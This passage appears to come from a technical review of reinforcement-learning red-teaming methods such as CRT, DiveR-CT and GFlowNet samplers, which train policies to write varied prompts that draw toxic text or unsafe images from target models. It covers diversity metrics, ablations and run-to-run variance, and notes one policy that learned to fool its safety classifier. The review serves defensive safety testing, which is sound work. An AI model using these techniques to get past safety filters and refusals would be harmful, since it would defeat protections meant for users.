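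$$D=1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

Suppose one policy generates prompts about mirrors 96% of the time and about each of the other four faults 1% of the time. Its diversity score is 0.078, although it covers all five faults. A policy that divides its prompts evenly between mirrors and steam scores 0.5 and misses the other three faults. A developer who wanted to find every fault would choose the policy with the lower score.

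The Vendi Score, one of the measures that Zhang and colleagues tested, is easier to interpret. One puts the similarities between all pairs of items in a matrix, divides it by the number of items, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and calculates

$$V=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

If prompts in the same group count as identical and prompts in different groups as completely dissimilar, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the prompts, so $k$ equal groups have a Vendi Score of exactly $k$. Embedding-based versions of the score were among the best measures in Zhang and colleagues' main test, agreeing with GPT-4o in 72% to 81% of comparisons. But the Vendi Score also gives little weight to rare groups. The policy that covers all five faults, with 96% of its prompts on mirrors, scores only 1.25. A variant from the same test that gives rare items more weight raises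 this to 1.9.

### More direct measures of coverage

One alternative is to count the distinct types of failure found. *ART* divides harmful content into seven categories and 81 keywords, which could serve as a checklist. A tester would assign each confirmed unsafe picture to an item on the list and report how many items had at least one picture, so rare types would count as much as common ones. However, a list contains only the failures somebody has already thought of, and a single item may still be broad enough to cover different failures, such as teapots in mirrors and teapots behind steam.

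If people sort the failures into types without a fixed list, the number of types that occur only once gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose 1,000 successful prompts include 20 types that appear once each. About 20 in 1,000 further successes from the same policy would then belong to a new type, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method. The estimate doesn't cover failures that the policy never reaches, so a collapsed policy could appear to have found almost all of the failures.

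Held-out failures can help estimate coverage. Human testers could compile 50 known kinds of failure, keep them out of the seed examples, and count how many the policy finds by itself. If it finds ten, its estimated coverage is 20%, provided that the 50 are reasonably typical of all failures. Testers could also withhold a whole category, for example by giving the policy seeds from six of the seven categories in ART, rewarding it for any unsafe picture, and checking whether it ever reaches the seventh. Wang and colleagues want varied images partly so that developers can fine-tune safety filters on a broader range of examples. To test whether the variety helps, one could fine-tune one filter on CRT's images and another on the same number of images from plain RL, then compare the two on failures that neither policy had found.

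People could also group the pictures themselves. Tevet and Berant found that human raters detected variety of content better than any automatic measure they tested, and their experiments suggest how to set up the task. Ratings of a whole set tracked the level of variety the researchers had set better than averages of pairwise ratings did, and cost a third as much. Raters found it hard to judge more than ten responses at once. They also tended to give badly written sets low marks for diversity, so Tevet and Berant asked them to rate quality separately first. These results come from short texts, and grouping pictures may be easier or harder.

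However, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that human evaluation can miss a lack of diversity, because raters don't notice when a model copies its training data. Similarly, someone who looks at ten unsafe pictures can't tell whether the policy has produced the same ten kinds thousands of times. To find out, people would have to define the groups from a sample, and software would then have to assign the remaining pictures to them.

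A vision-language model could do some of this sorting, but its judgments would need checking. When Zhang and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse of two sets, it picked the second in 87% of cases, even though they had randomly swapped the order. They then had it score each set separately, and its preferences matched those of individual human raters 80.6% of the time. The raters agreed only moderately with one another. *ART* adds that crowdsourced testing is expensive, that raters from different cultures may judge the same image differently, and that the welfare of people who do this work is hard to protect.

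## Results from chatbots and from harmless image prompts

Researchers have tested novelty bonuses far more often on language models than on image generators. The training problem is the same apart from the target and the classifier, so experiments on text are good evidence about collapse and bonus design. They can't show how much an image generator's pictures would vary.

### CRT on language models

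Hong and colleagues used two kinds of text task. In text continuation, the policy received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens. A version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews then continued the text. In instruction following, the policy received three sample instructions and wrote a fourth for the target to answer. The targets were GPT2-alpaca, a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions, and Dolly-v2-7B, a larger model with about seven billion parameters. A hate-speech classifier scored the replies.

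In text continuation, CRT drew about as many toxic replies as plain RL, and its prompts were clearly more varied. On both instruction-following targets, it drew more toxic replies than any baseline, again with more varied prompts. Hong and colleagues suspect that effective prompts were harder to find in instruction following, so the policy gained more from a wider search. The same reason may explain CRT's lead in the hate category on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where plain RL failed.

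Hong and colleagues then tested two stronger chatbots, Vicuna-7B and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Finding failures in these models took more attempts with every method, so each method generated 120,000 prompts instead of 40,000. CRT generated about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9, compared with about 500 for the baselines. The baseline figure is approximate, since one plain RL run on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced 8,395 such prompts.

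In these counts, two prompts are different if they differ by even one character, so "a teapot in a mirror" and "a teapot in the mirror" count as two. The hundredfold gain shows that CRT rarely repeated itself word for word, but the number of distinct failures could be far below 50,000.

### A bonus for varied replies

One baseline rewarded the policy for drawing varied replies from the chatbot, an idea from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), by Casper and colleagues. In Hong and colleagues' version, the bonus is the average distance between the embeddings of the chatbot's replies. The idea is appealing because the failures are in the replies, and varied prompts matter only if they expose varied failures.

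The bonus did little to stop repetition. On Vicuna-7B, this policy drew more toxic replies than CRT, but most of its prompts were identical. On Dolly-v2-7B, even the replies were less varied than CRT's. Hong and colleagues suggest that the bonus failed because it compared replies only within the current batch. A policy could repeat the same 128 prompts about 310 times over a run of 40,000 prompts and earn the same bonus each time.

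Randomness in the target makes even narrower behaviour possible, because a chatbot that samples its answers can give 128 different replies to one question. The examples from Dolly-v2-7B suggest that this happened, since the policy repeatedly asked almost the same question and received different answers.

A bonus for varied pictures has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues use a pool of earlier pictures to penalise repetition across rounds, but a vague prompt can still earn a variety bonus because the image generator's random noise makes its pictures differ. Starting every picture from the same noise would remove this source of variety, since a repeated prompt would then produce a repeated picture.

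### How CRT did in later comparisons

Several teams have since developed alternatives to CRT and used it as a baseline. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao and colleagues) turns the classifier score into a constraint. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy a specific goal and lets it make several attempts. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, and *Stable-GFlowNet* extends that approach.

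Each cell in the table gives the success rate, followed by a measure of variety if the paper reports one as a number. This measure is the average cosine distance between prompts for the first two comparisons, and the number of groups of similar successful prompts among 1,024 attempts for *Stable-GFlowNet*.

| Comparison | Target | Plain RL | CRT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT2-alpaca | 89%, 0.031 | 87%, 0.360 | 87%, 0.378 |
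| Beutel and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 96%, 0.02 | 69%, 0.08 | 79%, 0.14 |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemma-2b-it | 98% | 0% | 85% |
| *Stable-GFlowNet* | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 92%, 3 groups | 37%, 4 groups | 93%, 134 groups |

CRT's success rate ranges from zero to 87%, partly because of the choice of target model. GPT2-alpaca, one of the models that Hong and colleagues used, has little resistance to harmful prompts. When Zhao and colleagues switched to safety-trained Llama models and kept CRT's default weights, CRT's success rate dropped sharply. Lee and colleagues found no successful CRT prompts against Llama-2-7b-chat, even though the prompts were highly varied, with an average cosine distance of 0.85. CRT may have been able to earn almost no reward except for novelty, as may also have happened with Kharlapenko and colleagues' CRT policy on the strictly moderated image generator.

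CRT failed on Gemma-2b-it even though successful prompts existed. Plain RL succeeded with 98% of its prompts there, and although these were essentially a single prompt, CRT did not find even that one. The bonuses can help a policy escape a poor solution, but evidently they can also lead it away from a success. Lee and colleagues report that they struggled to balance novelty against success, and different weights might have worked. Hong and colleagues, using another classifier, did find 196 successful prompts for Llama-2-7b-chat.

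*Stable-GFlowNet* also found little variety in CRT's successful prompts. About 376 of CRT's 1,024 prompts succeeded, but they formed only four groups at a similarity threshold of 0.7. A language model shown a few examples, with no RL, succeeded about 26 times but covered 21 groups.

This finding conflicts less with Zhao and colleagues' diversity score of 0.360 than it may appear to, since two unrelated groups of equal size would score 0.5. *Stable-GFlowNet* also tests only the finished policy, with one fixed input, so a CRT policy that had moved from subject to subject during training would look narrow. But Beutel and colleagues read the prompts from their CRT baseline and found them fairly uniform despite the improved scores.

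### Combining novelty with success

To compare CRT fairly with DiveR-CT, Zhao and colleagues lowered CRT's weight on the classifier score until the two methods' success rates roughly matched at three levels.

| Success rate (CRT, DiveR-CT) | Lexical diversity (CRT, DiveR-CT) | Semantic diversity (CRT, DiveR-CT) |
|---|---|---|
| 87%, 87% | 0.570, 0.746 | 0.360, 0.378 |
| 69%, 69% | 0.802, 0.834 | 0.363, 0.391 |
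| 44%, 49% | 0.829, 0.843 | 0.355, 0.402 |

DiveR-CT scored higher than CRT throughout, although at the highest success rate the gap in semantic diversity is within the spread of the three runs. As CRT's success rate fell from 87% to 44%, the wording of its prompts became much more varied, but their semantic diversity hardly changed.

DiveR-CT differs from CRT in its constraint and its neighbour bonus, which compares each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours. When Zhao and colleagues added only the neighbour bonus to CRT, semantic diversity rose from 0.355 to 0.387 at a success rate of 48%, about two thirds of the gap between CRT and DiveR-CT at the lowest level. On the Vendi Score, the bonus closed only about 40% of the gap, so the constraint probably helped as well.

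The constraint also makes the success rate easier to control. Thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 produced rates of 87%, 69% and 49%. On the Llama models, DiveR-CT kept a success rate close to plain RL's because the weight on its constraint adjusts during training. With a classifier that covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT also found cybersecurity failures that CRT and plain RL missed. This adds only one category, but it shows a gain in coverage without relying on a similarity score.

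Beutel and colleagues multiply the parts of the reward instead of adding them:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{novelty}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

Before training, a language model generates a large set of goals, each with a sample prompt and a yes-or-no question for judging whether the target's reply met the goal. $R_{\text{success}}$ combines the answer to this question with the score of a general moderation classifier. $R_{\text{example}}$ rewards the policy for staying close to the sample prompt, and $R_{\text{length}}$ discourages it from adding filler to make its prompts more varied.

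Multiplication makes it harder for novelty to compensate for failure. Under CRT's sum, a nearly harmless prompt with a score of 0.05 and a novelty of 1 gets a higher reward than a successful one with a score of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.1. Under multiplication, the successful prompt gets the higher reward if the other factors are equal, because its product is 0.09 and the other's is 0.05.

The policy makes several attempts at each goal, five in training and ten in testing, and it can see its earlier attempts. A CRT policy never sees the reference pool and learns about repetition only through its reward. In Beutel and colleagues' system, the policy can read what it has just tried and write something else. Its novelty reward after the first attempt is

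$$R_{\text{novelty}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}(x_t,x_T),$$

where $x_T$ is the current prompt, $x_t$ is an earlier one for the same goal, and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In one version, they first remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. The reward then concerns how the policy asks, since the goals already vary what it asks for.

With goals and sample prompts but only one attempt per goal in training, the policy reached a diversity of 0.11 and a success rate of 89%, compared with 0.08 and 69% for CRT. Training on repeated attempts raised diversity to 0.15, with a success rate of 86%. The difference in success rate between the policy and CRT is weak evidence, because CRT's rate varied greatly across three runs.

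The goals contributed less than the design suggests. Only 3% of the prompts from the policies trained on repeated attempts met their specific goals, compared with 15% for the single-attempt version and 1% for CRT. Beutel and colleagues explain that the policy mostly optimized the moderation score rather than the answer to the question about the goal. In their ablations, staying close to the sample prompt increased diversity more than that question did. Wang and colleagues' plain RL policies likewise wrote almost the same prompt for 500 different seed examples. Varied inputs evidently have little effect unless the reward depends on the policy using them.

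### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, learns to sample outputs in proportion to their reward, so it should write a prompt with three times the reward of another three times as often. Lee and colleagues define the reward of a prompt as

$$W(x)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}[\log R(y)]\right)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/g},$$

where $R(y)$ is the classifier score of a reply and $b$ and $g$ set how much weight to give the score and ordinary language. They train the policy to minimise

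$$\left(\log Z+\log\pi(x)-\log W(x)\right)^2.$$

If this is zero for every prompt, then $\pi(x)=W(x)/Z$. Since probabilities add up to 1, $Z$ must be the total reward of all possible prompts. Nobody can calculate that sum, so the algorithm learns an estimate of it along with the policy.

Whether this produces variety depends on $b$. If the mirror and broken-china prompts from the teapot example, which score 0.95 and 0.85, are equally likely under the reference model and their scores don't vary, the odds in favor of the mirror prompt are $(0.95/0.85)^{1/b}$. That is about 1.1 to 1 at $b=1$, 3 to 1 at $b=0.1$ and 68,000 to 1 at $b=0.01$. The last is more lopsided than the 8,900 to 1 under CRT's KL penalty and entropy bonus. Lee and colleagues tried values across this range and found that the GFlowNet alone lost much of either its diversity or its success.

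The desired distribution also has much the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a kind of RL that rewards entropy. The advantage of GFlowNets over CRT must therefore come largely from the settings and the training method. About half of their training examples are stored prompts, and they sample many of the new ones at varying temperatures. Stored prompts let a GFlowNet keep learning from a successful prompt that the policy has almost stopped writing. Adding an entropy bonus to PPO doesn't allow this, because PPO learns only from its latest batch.

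The GFlowNet alone succeeded with only 12% of its prompts against Gemma-2b-it, perhaps because successes were too rare to guide it. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every prompt from training that passed thresholds for classifier score and ordinary language, then trained the original model to imitate all of them equally. This raised the success rate to 85%. The second stage lets the final policy learn from successes across the whole run, including those the first policy had stopped generating.

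For Llama-2-7b-chat, the two stages took about 44 hours of computing time, compared with 103 hours for CRT, and achieved a success rate of 63% with an average cosine distance of 0.68. Lee and colleagues could not apply the second stage to CRT's prompts because CRT had found no successful prompts to imitate. Zhao and colleagues object that the GFlowNet approach depends on an initial collection of 3,003 known harmful prompts and gives the policy no incentive to look for new kinds of failure.

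*Stable-GFlowNet* removes the estimate of $Z$, which can make training unstable. It compares two prompts at a time and minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2,$$

where $R(x)$ is the average classifier score of the replies to a prompt. $Z$ would be the same for both prompts, so it cancels out. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal scores, since the difference may be noise. GRPO, by contrast, can magnify such differences.

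The largest gain came from using a fluency rule to limit nonsense prompts. Without one, neither the older GFlowNet objective nor the pairwise one produced a successful prompt. The classifier often gave nonsense a score of 0.2 or 0.3. When prompts are sampled in proportion to their scores, a nonsense prompt that scores 0.25 is still about a quarter as likely to be chosen as a successful one that scores 0.95. Because there are far more nonsense prompts than meaningful ones, most of the sampled prompts are nonsense.

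Multiplying the reward by the prompt's probability under the reference model raised the result to 14 groups with the older objective and 20 with the pairwise one. *Stable-GFlowNet* instead sets the reward to zero if the average log-probability of a prompt's least likely tokens is too low. With this rule, the result was 67 groups with the older objective and 108 with the pairwise one, and ignoring near-ties raised the pairwise result to 121. The rule sets a minimum standard of fluency but does not otherwise favour common phrases over rare ones, so the policy can explore more widely.

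### Collapse without a safety classifier

Policies also collapse when they learn to write harmless prompts for attractive pictures. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained GPT-2 to rewrite a user's prompt so that the resulting picture looks better and still matches the request. One model scored the picture's attractiveness, and another scored its match to the original prompt.

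Promptist, an earlier system trained with RL for the same task, tended to add similar endings to different prompts. It might add nearly the same words to a prompt for a copper teapot as to one for a harbour at dawn. Yun and colleagues replaced RL with a GFlowNet, but a straightforward version also collapsed. The experiment involved no unsafe content, so collapse can't be unique to safety classifiers or to targets trained to refuse.

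To explain the collapse, Yun and colleagues counted "dormant" neurons, which are much less active on average than others in the same layer. The share of dormant neurons grew during training while the prompts became less varied. They conclude that the network was losing its ability to learn new patterns. The two trends are consistent with this, but they don't prove that dormant neurons caused the collapse. Yun and colleagues also blame the fact that the network gets no reward until the prompt is finished.

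They made three changes to address these problems:

- They periodically reset the last layer of the network that estimates future reward, but left the policy itself alone, because resetting it could make training unstable.
- They reused stored prompts during training and chose those with high rewards more often, so that the system could recover quickly after each reset.
- They gave the policy feedback at every token on how natural the text was so far. The reward for the picture still arrived only at the end.

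The complete method reportedly produced effective and varied prompts and also worked with other image generators. In red teaming, feedback at each token could help with fluency, but it would not show which words had led to an unsafe image.

### Repairing the target with varied prompts

Three of the teams tested whether training a chatbot to refuse varied prompts makes it resist a wider range of attacks, as it should if such prompts expose more kinds of failure.

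Zhao and colleagues tested CRT's bonuses most directly. They trained separate copies of GPT2-alpaca to refuse successful prompts from plain RL, CRT or DiveR-CT, adding a fixed proportion of ordinary instructions to the training data. On test prompts from outside sources, the model trained on CRT's prompts was safer than the one trained on plain RL's, and the one trained on DiveR-CT's was safer still. This is stronger evidence than a diversity score, because the test prompts had no connection to the bonuses or the policies.

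Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma-2b-it. The version trained to refuse their GFlowNet prompts was the most resistant to the other RL methods, while versions trained to refuse the other methods' prompts remained vulnerable to GFlowNet prompts. The comparison with CRT is uninformative because none of CRT's prompts had worked on Gemma-2b-it before this training.

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, 23% of the new method's prompts still succeeded after the target had learned to refuse the older GFlowNet's prompts. When the target had instead learned to refuse the new method's prompts, only 0.03% of the older method's prompts succeeded. The two methods had almost the same success rate before the target learned to refuse either set, so the new method's advantage probably reflects broader coverage.

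### Applying these methods to image generators

The work described here does not test any of these four alternatives to CRT for red-teaming image generators. Zhao and colleagues mention image generators as a possible application, and Lee and colleagues leave them to future research.

The nearest-neighbour bonus is the easiest to transfer because it needs only the prompts' embeddings. One could also use it on pictures, in place of the average similarity in Wang and colleagues' image bonus. But gains in prompt variety may shrink when a generator turns the prompts into pictures, as they did for CRT, so 134 groups of prompts might produce far fewer groups of pictures.

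GFlowNets have at least worked for harmless image prompts, and Lee and colleagues' second stage could save time when testing several image generators. To adapt to a new chatbot, they rescored their stored prompts on it and repeated only the second stage. This worked better than using the old policy unchanged. Doing the same for an image generator would require new pictures for the stored prompts, but not another run of the RL stage, which took Wang and colleagues about 60 hours per policy. Because scores are noisy, Lee and colleagues averaged them over several replies to each prompt, and averaging over several pictures would take much longer.

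Using a constraint instead of a fixed weight could help with guarded image generators, where CRT has already failed, but it would depend heavily on the classifier. A policy that fooled its classifier, as Kharlapenko and colleagues' CRT policy did, would appear to have met DiveR-CT's threshold, and it could spend the rest of training finding new ways to fool the classifier.

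## Ablations and repeated runs: which terms matter and how stable training is

CRT adds three bonuses to plain RL, so comparing the two methods doesn't show which bonus makes the difference. Researchers test this with ablations, removing or changing one part of a method and training again. Hong and colleagues ran ablations on the text-continuation task, and Wang and colleagues ran a smaller set on an image generator. Both teams present the results as graphs, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

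### The KL weight and the temperature

Plain RL already has two settings that affect variety, the KL weight and the sampling temperature. Hong and colleagues first checked whether changing either one could replace the novelty bonuses.

They tried KL weights above and below their usual 0.001. Higher weights made the prompts more varied but drew fewer toxic replies, and no weight matched CRT on both counts. The formula for the optimal policy explains the trade-off. With only a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each prompt's probability under the reference model by $e^{R/\beta}$ and renormalizes. At a KL weight of $\beta=0.1$, a score of $R=0.9$ multiplies the probability by $e^9$, or about 8,100. If the reference model writes such a prompt once in 100,000 attempts and all its other prompts score 0, the optimal policy succeeds only about 7.5% of the time, and the rest of its output is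 as varied as ordinary language but draws no toxic replies.

The usual temperature in these experiments was 0.7. Raising it made plain RL's prompts more varied, but even at 2.0 they were much less varied than CRT's prompts at 0.7. This may be because a policy can learn to offset the temperature. At a temperature of 2, a policy that learns odds of 10,000 to 1 between two tokens still samples the likelier one 100 times as often. A policy can't offset a novelty bonus this way, because the bonus depends on the prompts it has written.

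### Removing and reweighting the bonuses

Adding only the entropy bonus to plain RL slightly raised embedding diversity and the share of toxic replies but left SelfBLEU diversity unchanged, plausibly because this bonus doesn't take earlier prompts into account. The novelty bonuses had a clearer effect. The SelfBLEU bonus raised both diversity measures, and combining all three bonuses gave the most varied prompts, with about as many toxic replies as the other versions.

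The SelfBLEU bonus's effect on embedding diversity is the most informative of these results, because that bonus doesn't directly reward differences in meaning. But nonsense can also raise embedding diversity, and Hong and colleagues describe the gibberish penalty only for their instruction-following experiments, so some of the gain may come from less readable prompts.

They also varied the weight of each bonus. A weight of 1.0 worked best for both novelty bonuses, perhaps because it gives them about the same range as the classifier score. The entropy weight, which they set to 0.01, made little difference below 1.0, but at 1.0 effectiveness dropped considerably.

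The drop occurs because, at a weight of 1.0, a policy would gain 1 point by spreading its output over 2.7 times as many equally likely prompts, which is as much as it could gain by going from complete failure to complete success.

Hong and colleagues ran this sweep on an easy target and used the same weights in all their experiments. Other teams later found that CRT rarely or never succeeded on safety-trained chatbots, so weights that suit one target can fail on another.

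*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods, including plain RL, CRT and DiveR-CT, using the same PPO code. Small differences in RL code can change the results, so comparisons between separately written programs are unreliable. The policy and targets were all GPT-2 models, and each method ran with three random seeds and 50,000 prompts.

One of the five methods was CALM, which Zheng had developed earlier. It gives a novelty bonus at every token instead of only at the end of the prompt. CALM found high-scoring prompts faster than DiveR-CT, but its prompts were less varied.

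Zheng and colleagues also replaced DiveR-CT's bonus with one that grows with the distance to a prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour. On text continuation, the new version clearly beat CRT and DiveR-CT on a score that combines toxicity and diversity. But that score measures diversity with the same nearest-neighbour distance, so training had directly rewarded the new version for part of what the score measures. On instruction following, the new version did only about as well as the existing methods.

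### Differences between training runs

Two runs with identical settings can end very differently because RL depends on which prompts the policy happens to try early on. Hong and colleagues investigated this after their results for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct varied widely. Plain RL found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 distinct prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 in four runs with different random seeds, while CRT found about 50,000.

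Two of the four runs found successful prompts and two failed. Only one run found more than 69 different high-scoring prompts, so one of the two successful runs found 69 or fewer. The average across the four runs is about 2,130 and the median is 54, so no single figure describes plain RL well on this target.

Even the best plain RL run found only about a sixth as many prompts as CRT, so the choice of run can't explain CRT's advantage. Pooling all four runs would give at most 8,514 prompts, from four times as many attempts. But Hong and colleagues don't list CRT's results for each seed, so its stability is harder to judge. Four runs that each found 50,000 prompts would have the same average as three that found about 67,000 and one that found none. Beutel and colleagues' CRT runs on another chatbot varied greatly.

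Four runs are also too few to estimate how often plain RL fails. With two failures in four, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 7% to 93%. Three runs, the usual number in these experiments, can easily miss an important outcome. If a quarter of all runs end like the one with 8,395 prompts, a set of three runs has a 42% chance of including none of them.

Variation between runs can be useful if each run collapses onto a different failure. In the teapot example, if every run settled on one of the five faults at random, four runs would cover about three faults on average. Real runs would probably overlap more, because training favours faults that score highly or that the starting model already tends to find. A fair test of a novelty bonus could therefore compare one long CRT run with several short plain RL runs with the same total number of prompts.

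The length of training also matters. Hong and colleagues based the number of epochs on the first method to average a reward above 0.9 for ten epochs in a row, and trained the other methods for just as long. This treats every method equally, but it can stop a slow run before it finds anything.

### Batch size, LoRA and the KL penalty

Larger batches made training more stable in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. They tried batches of 64, 128 and 256 prompts per round of updates, and 256 worked best in most experiments. Going from 64 to 256 roughly halves the random error in the average update, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. But larger batches also mean fewer rounds, as a total of 50,000 prompts allows about 780 rounds of 64 but only about 195 rounds of 256.

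They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of training a model without changing its original weights. For each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{s}{r}\,BA.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ limits how complex the change can be, and $s$ sets its scale. Wang and colleagues used $r=32$ and $s=16$, as did Hong and colleagues in their instruction-following experiments. For a $768 \times 768$ matrix, this rank means training about 49,000 numbers instead of 590,000.

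In Zheng and colleagues' main example, CRT scored about the same with and without the KL penalty, and did much worse only when they removed LoRA as well. They conclude that both LoRA and the KL penalty are necessary, but this result supports a weaker claim. LoRA may make the KL penalty redundant, since both restrict how far the policy can move from the original model. Removing the penalty was also unlikely to make much difference because its weight was only 0.001.

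### Ablations on an image generator

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of their reward terms on one category, nudity, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. The lexical and semantic bonuses made the prompts more varied and kept the policy from settling too early on a poor solution. They helped most with the hardest objective, which required a prompt to meet several conditions at once. The bonuses can therefore improve effectiveness as well as variety, as CRT's result for hate on the same generator also suggests. The team discusses the two bonuses together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

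The image bonus made the pictures more varied but led to slightly worse results on other measures. Wang and colleagues consider it optional, for use when visual variety matters enough to accept those results. This is encouraging for testers who want varied pictures, because the text bonuses alone had increased image diversity only modestly in the CRT comparison. But the evidence comes from one category on one generator, and the team doesn't report how much the results vary between runs.

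Their experiments on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium suggest that another reward can easily outweigh the bonuses. One reward restricts the prompts' vocabulary. The policy seldom earned it in the nudity category, so they raised that reward's weight from 1 to 5 for that setting only. The resulting policy had the lowest diversity of the six they trained, on all three measures. The table compares it with the policies for nudity on the older generator and for the other categories on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

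| Generator and category | Weight of vocabulary reward | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Image diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, nudity | 1 | 0.713 | 0.352 | 0.370 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, nudity | 5 | 0.551 | 0.186 | 0.220 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, violence | 1 | 0.727 | 0.556 | 0.469 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, hate | 1 | 0.684 | 0.600 | 0.458 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low diversity to the higher weight. This is plausible because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so multiplying one weight by five has almost the same effect as dividing all the others by five. Suppose that half the prompts in a group earn a vocabulary reward of 0.9 and the other half earn nothing. Ignoring the other rewards, the standard deviation is 0.45 at a weight of 1 and 2.25 at a weight of 5. If one prompt's average similarity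 to the pool is 0.1 lower than another's, its advantage is greater by about 0.22 at a weight of 1 but only 0.04 at a weight of 5.

The category and the generator may also be partly responsible, since plain RL and CRT also had their lowest image diversity in this setting, and neither used the vocabulary reward. Wang and colleagues don't report a run at a weight of 1 for this setting, so the size of the effect is unknown.

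### What makes a larger policy stable, and what it costs

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct instead of GPT-2. They say it has more knowledge, follows instructions better and is more stable during RL. They also trained the policy on example prompts before RL and used LoRA to make training more stable. Their ablation covers only the reward terms, so it doesn't test any of these three choices.

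Training on examples before RL could help because GRPO learns little from a group in which every prompt fails, and starting with a policy that sometimes succeeds makes such groups less common. A group of eight has only an 8% chance of containing a success if 1% of prompts succeed, but an 83% chance if 20% do.

The examples also teach the policy to give many different answers to the same seed prompt, because for each category Wang and colleagues paired each of 500 seeds with ten prompts drawn at random from a collection of 1,500. Some of the variety in their final policies may therefore come from this imitation stage, with the novelty bonuses helping to preserve it during RL.

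The supervised stage took about two hours, and a single policy can be the starting point for every generator and category. RL then took about 60 hours per policy on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processor. If each batch of 64 prompts was used for four updates, as the settings suggest, a run of 4,000 updates needed about 64,000 pictures, or one every 3.4 seconds.

Zheng and colleagues' text experiments took 30 to 60 minutes each on a consumer graphics card. Image runs take much longer, which helps to explain why there are so few ablations on image generators. For just one category on one generator, training the full method and three versions that each lack one diversity bonus, with three seeds per version, would take about 720 hours, or 30 days, on one processor.

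Novelty bonuses can be slow to compute even for text alone. Zheng and colleagues found that SelfBLEU became too slow as the prompt history grew, so they compared each prompt with a sample of the history instead of all of it. The sample is at most three times the batch size, which is 768 prompts at their default setting. Their version of CRT therefore differs from the original, and the smaller sample probably also delays saturation of the SelfBLEU bonus.

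### Setting the weights automatically

Hong and colleagues list the need to tune bonus weights as a limitation of CRT. The best weight may change during training, since a policy needs to explore more when it has found nothing than when it has already found several kinds of failure.

A constraint can adjust a weight during training, but the adjustment can itself be unstable. In Zheng and colleagues' version of DiveR-CT, the constraint limits how much gibberish the policy writes. The standard rule changes the weight $\mu$ of the gibberish penalty after each round:

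$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\eta\,(G-\tau),$$

where $G$ is the average gibberish score, $\tau$ is the limit and $\eta$ is the step size. A badly chosen step size makes the weight swing sharply up and down. Zheng and colleagues replaced this rule with one that moves the weight towards 1 when the policy exceeds the limit and towards 0 when it doesn't, regardless of the size of the gap. The weight then changed more smoothly and the policy wrote less gibberish.

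They also report that the constrained methods outperformed CRT, which they attribute to the constraint. But DiveR-CT also replaces CRT's average-similarity bonus with a nearest-neighbour bonus, so either change could explain its lead.

Hong and colleagues suggest a different remedy, called extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO). Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, developed it for video games, where a novelty bonus helps in some games and hurts in others. EIPO puts the main reward first. It maximises the sum of the main reward and the bonus, but requires the policy to earn as much main reward as the best policy that ignores the bonus:

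$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{\text{main}}(\pi)+J_{\text{bonus}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{main}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{main}}(\pi').$$

Nobody knows the best possible main reward in advance, so EIPO estimates it by training a second policy alongside the first:

1. One policy learns from the main reward alone, and the other learns from $(1+\alpha)$ times the main reward plus the bonus.
2. Training alternates between the two policies and switches when the current one stops making progress. Each policy learns from data that the other has collected, which saves time.
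3. If the policy with the bonus earns less main reward than the other, $\alpha$ rises and the bonus counts for less. If it earns more, $\alpha$ falls.

In red teaming, the classifier score would be the main reward. At $\alpha=0$, a prompt whose novelty bonus is 0.1 higher can make up for a score that is 0.1 lower. At $\alpha=4$, the bonus would have to be 0.5 higher to make up for the same drop in score.

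Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games and reported consistent gains. EIPO did as well as ordinary training with the bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the bonus helps, and as well as training without it in *James Bond*, where it hurts.

EIPO seems well suited to cases like Lee and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-2b-it, where plain RL succeeded and CRT didn't. The second policy would have succeeded, and $\alpha$ would have risen until the classifier score mattered more. Where plain RL also fails, the second policy's score is easy to match, so the first policy can keep exploring.

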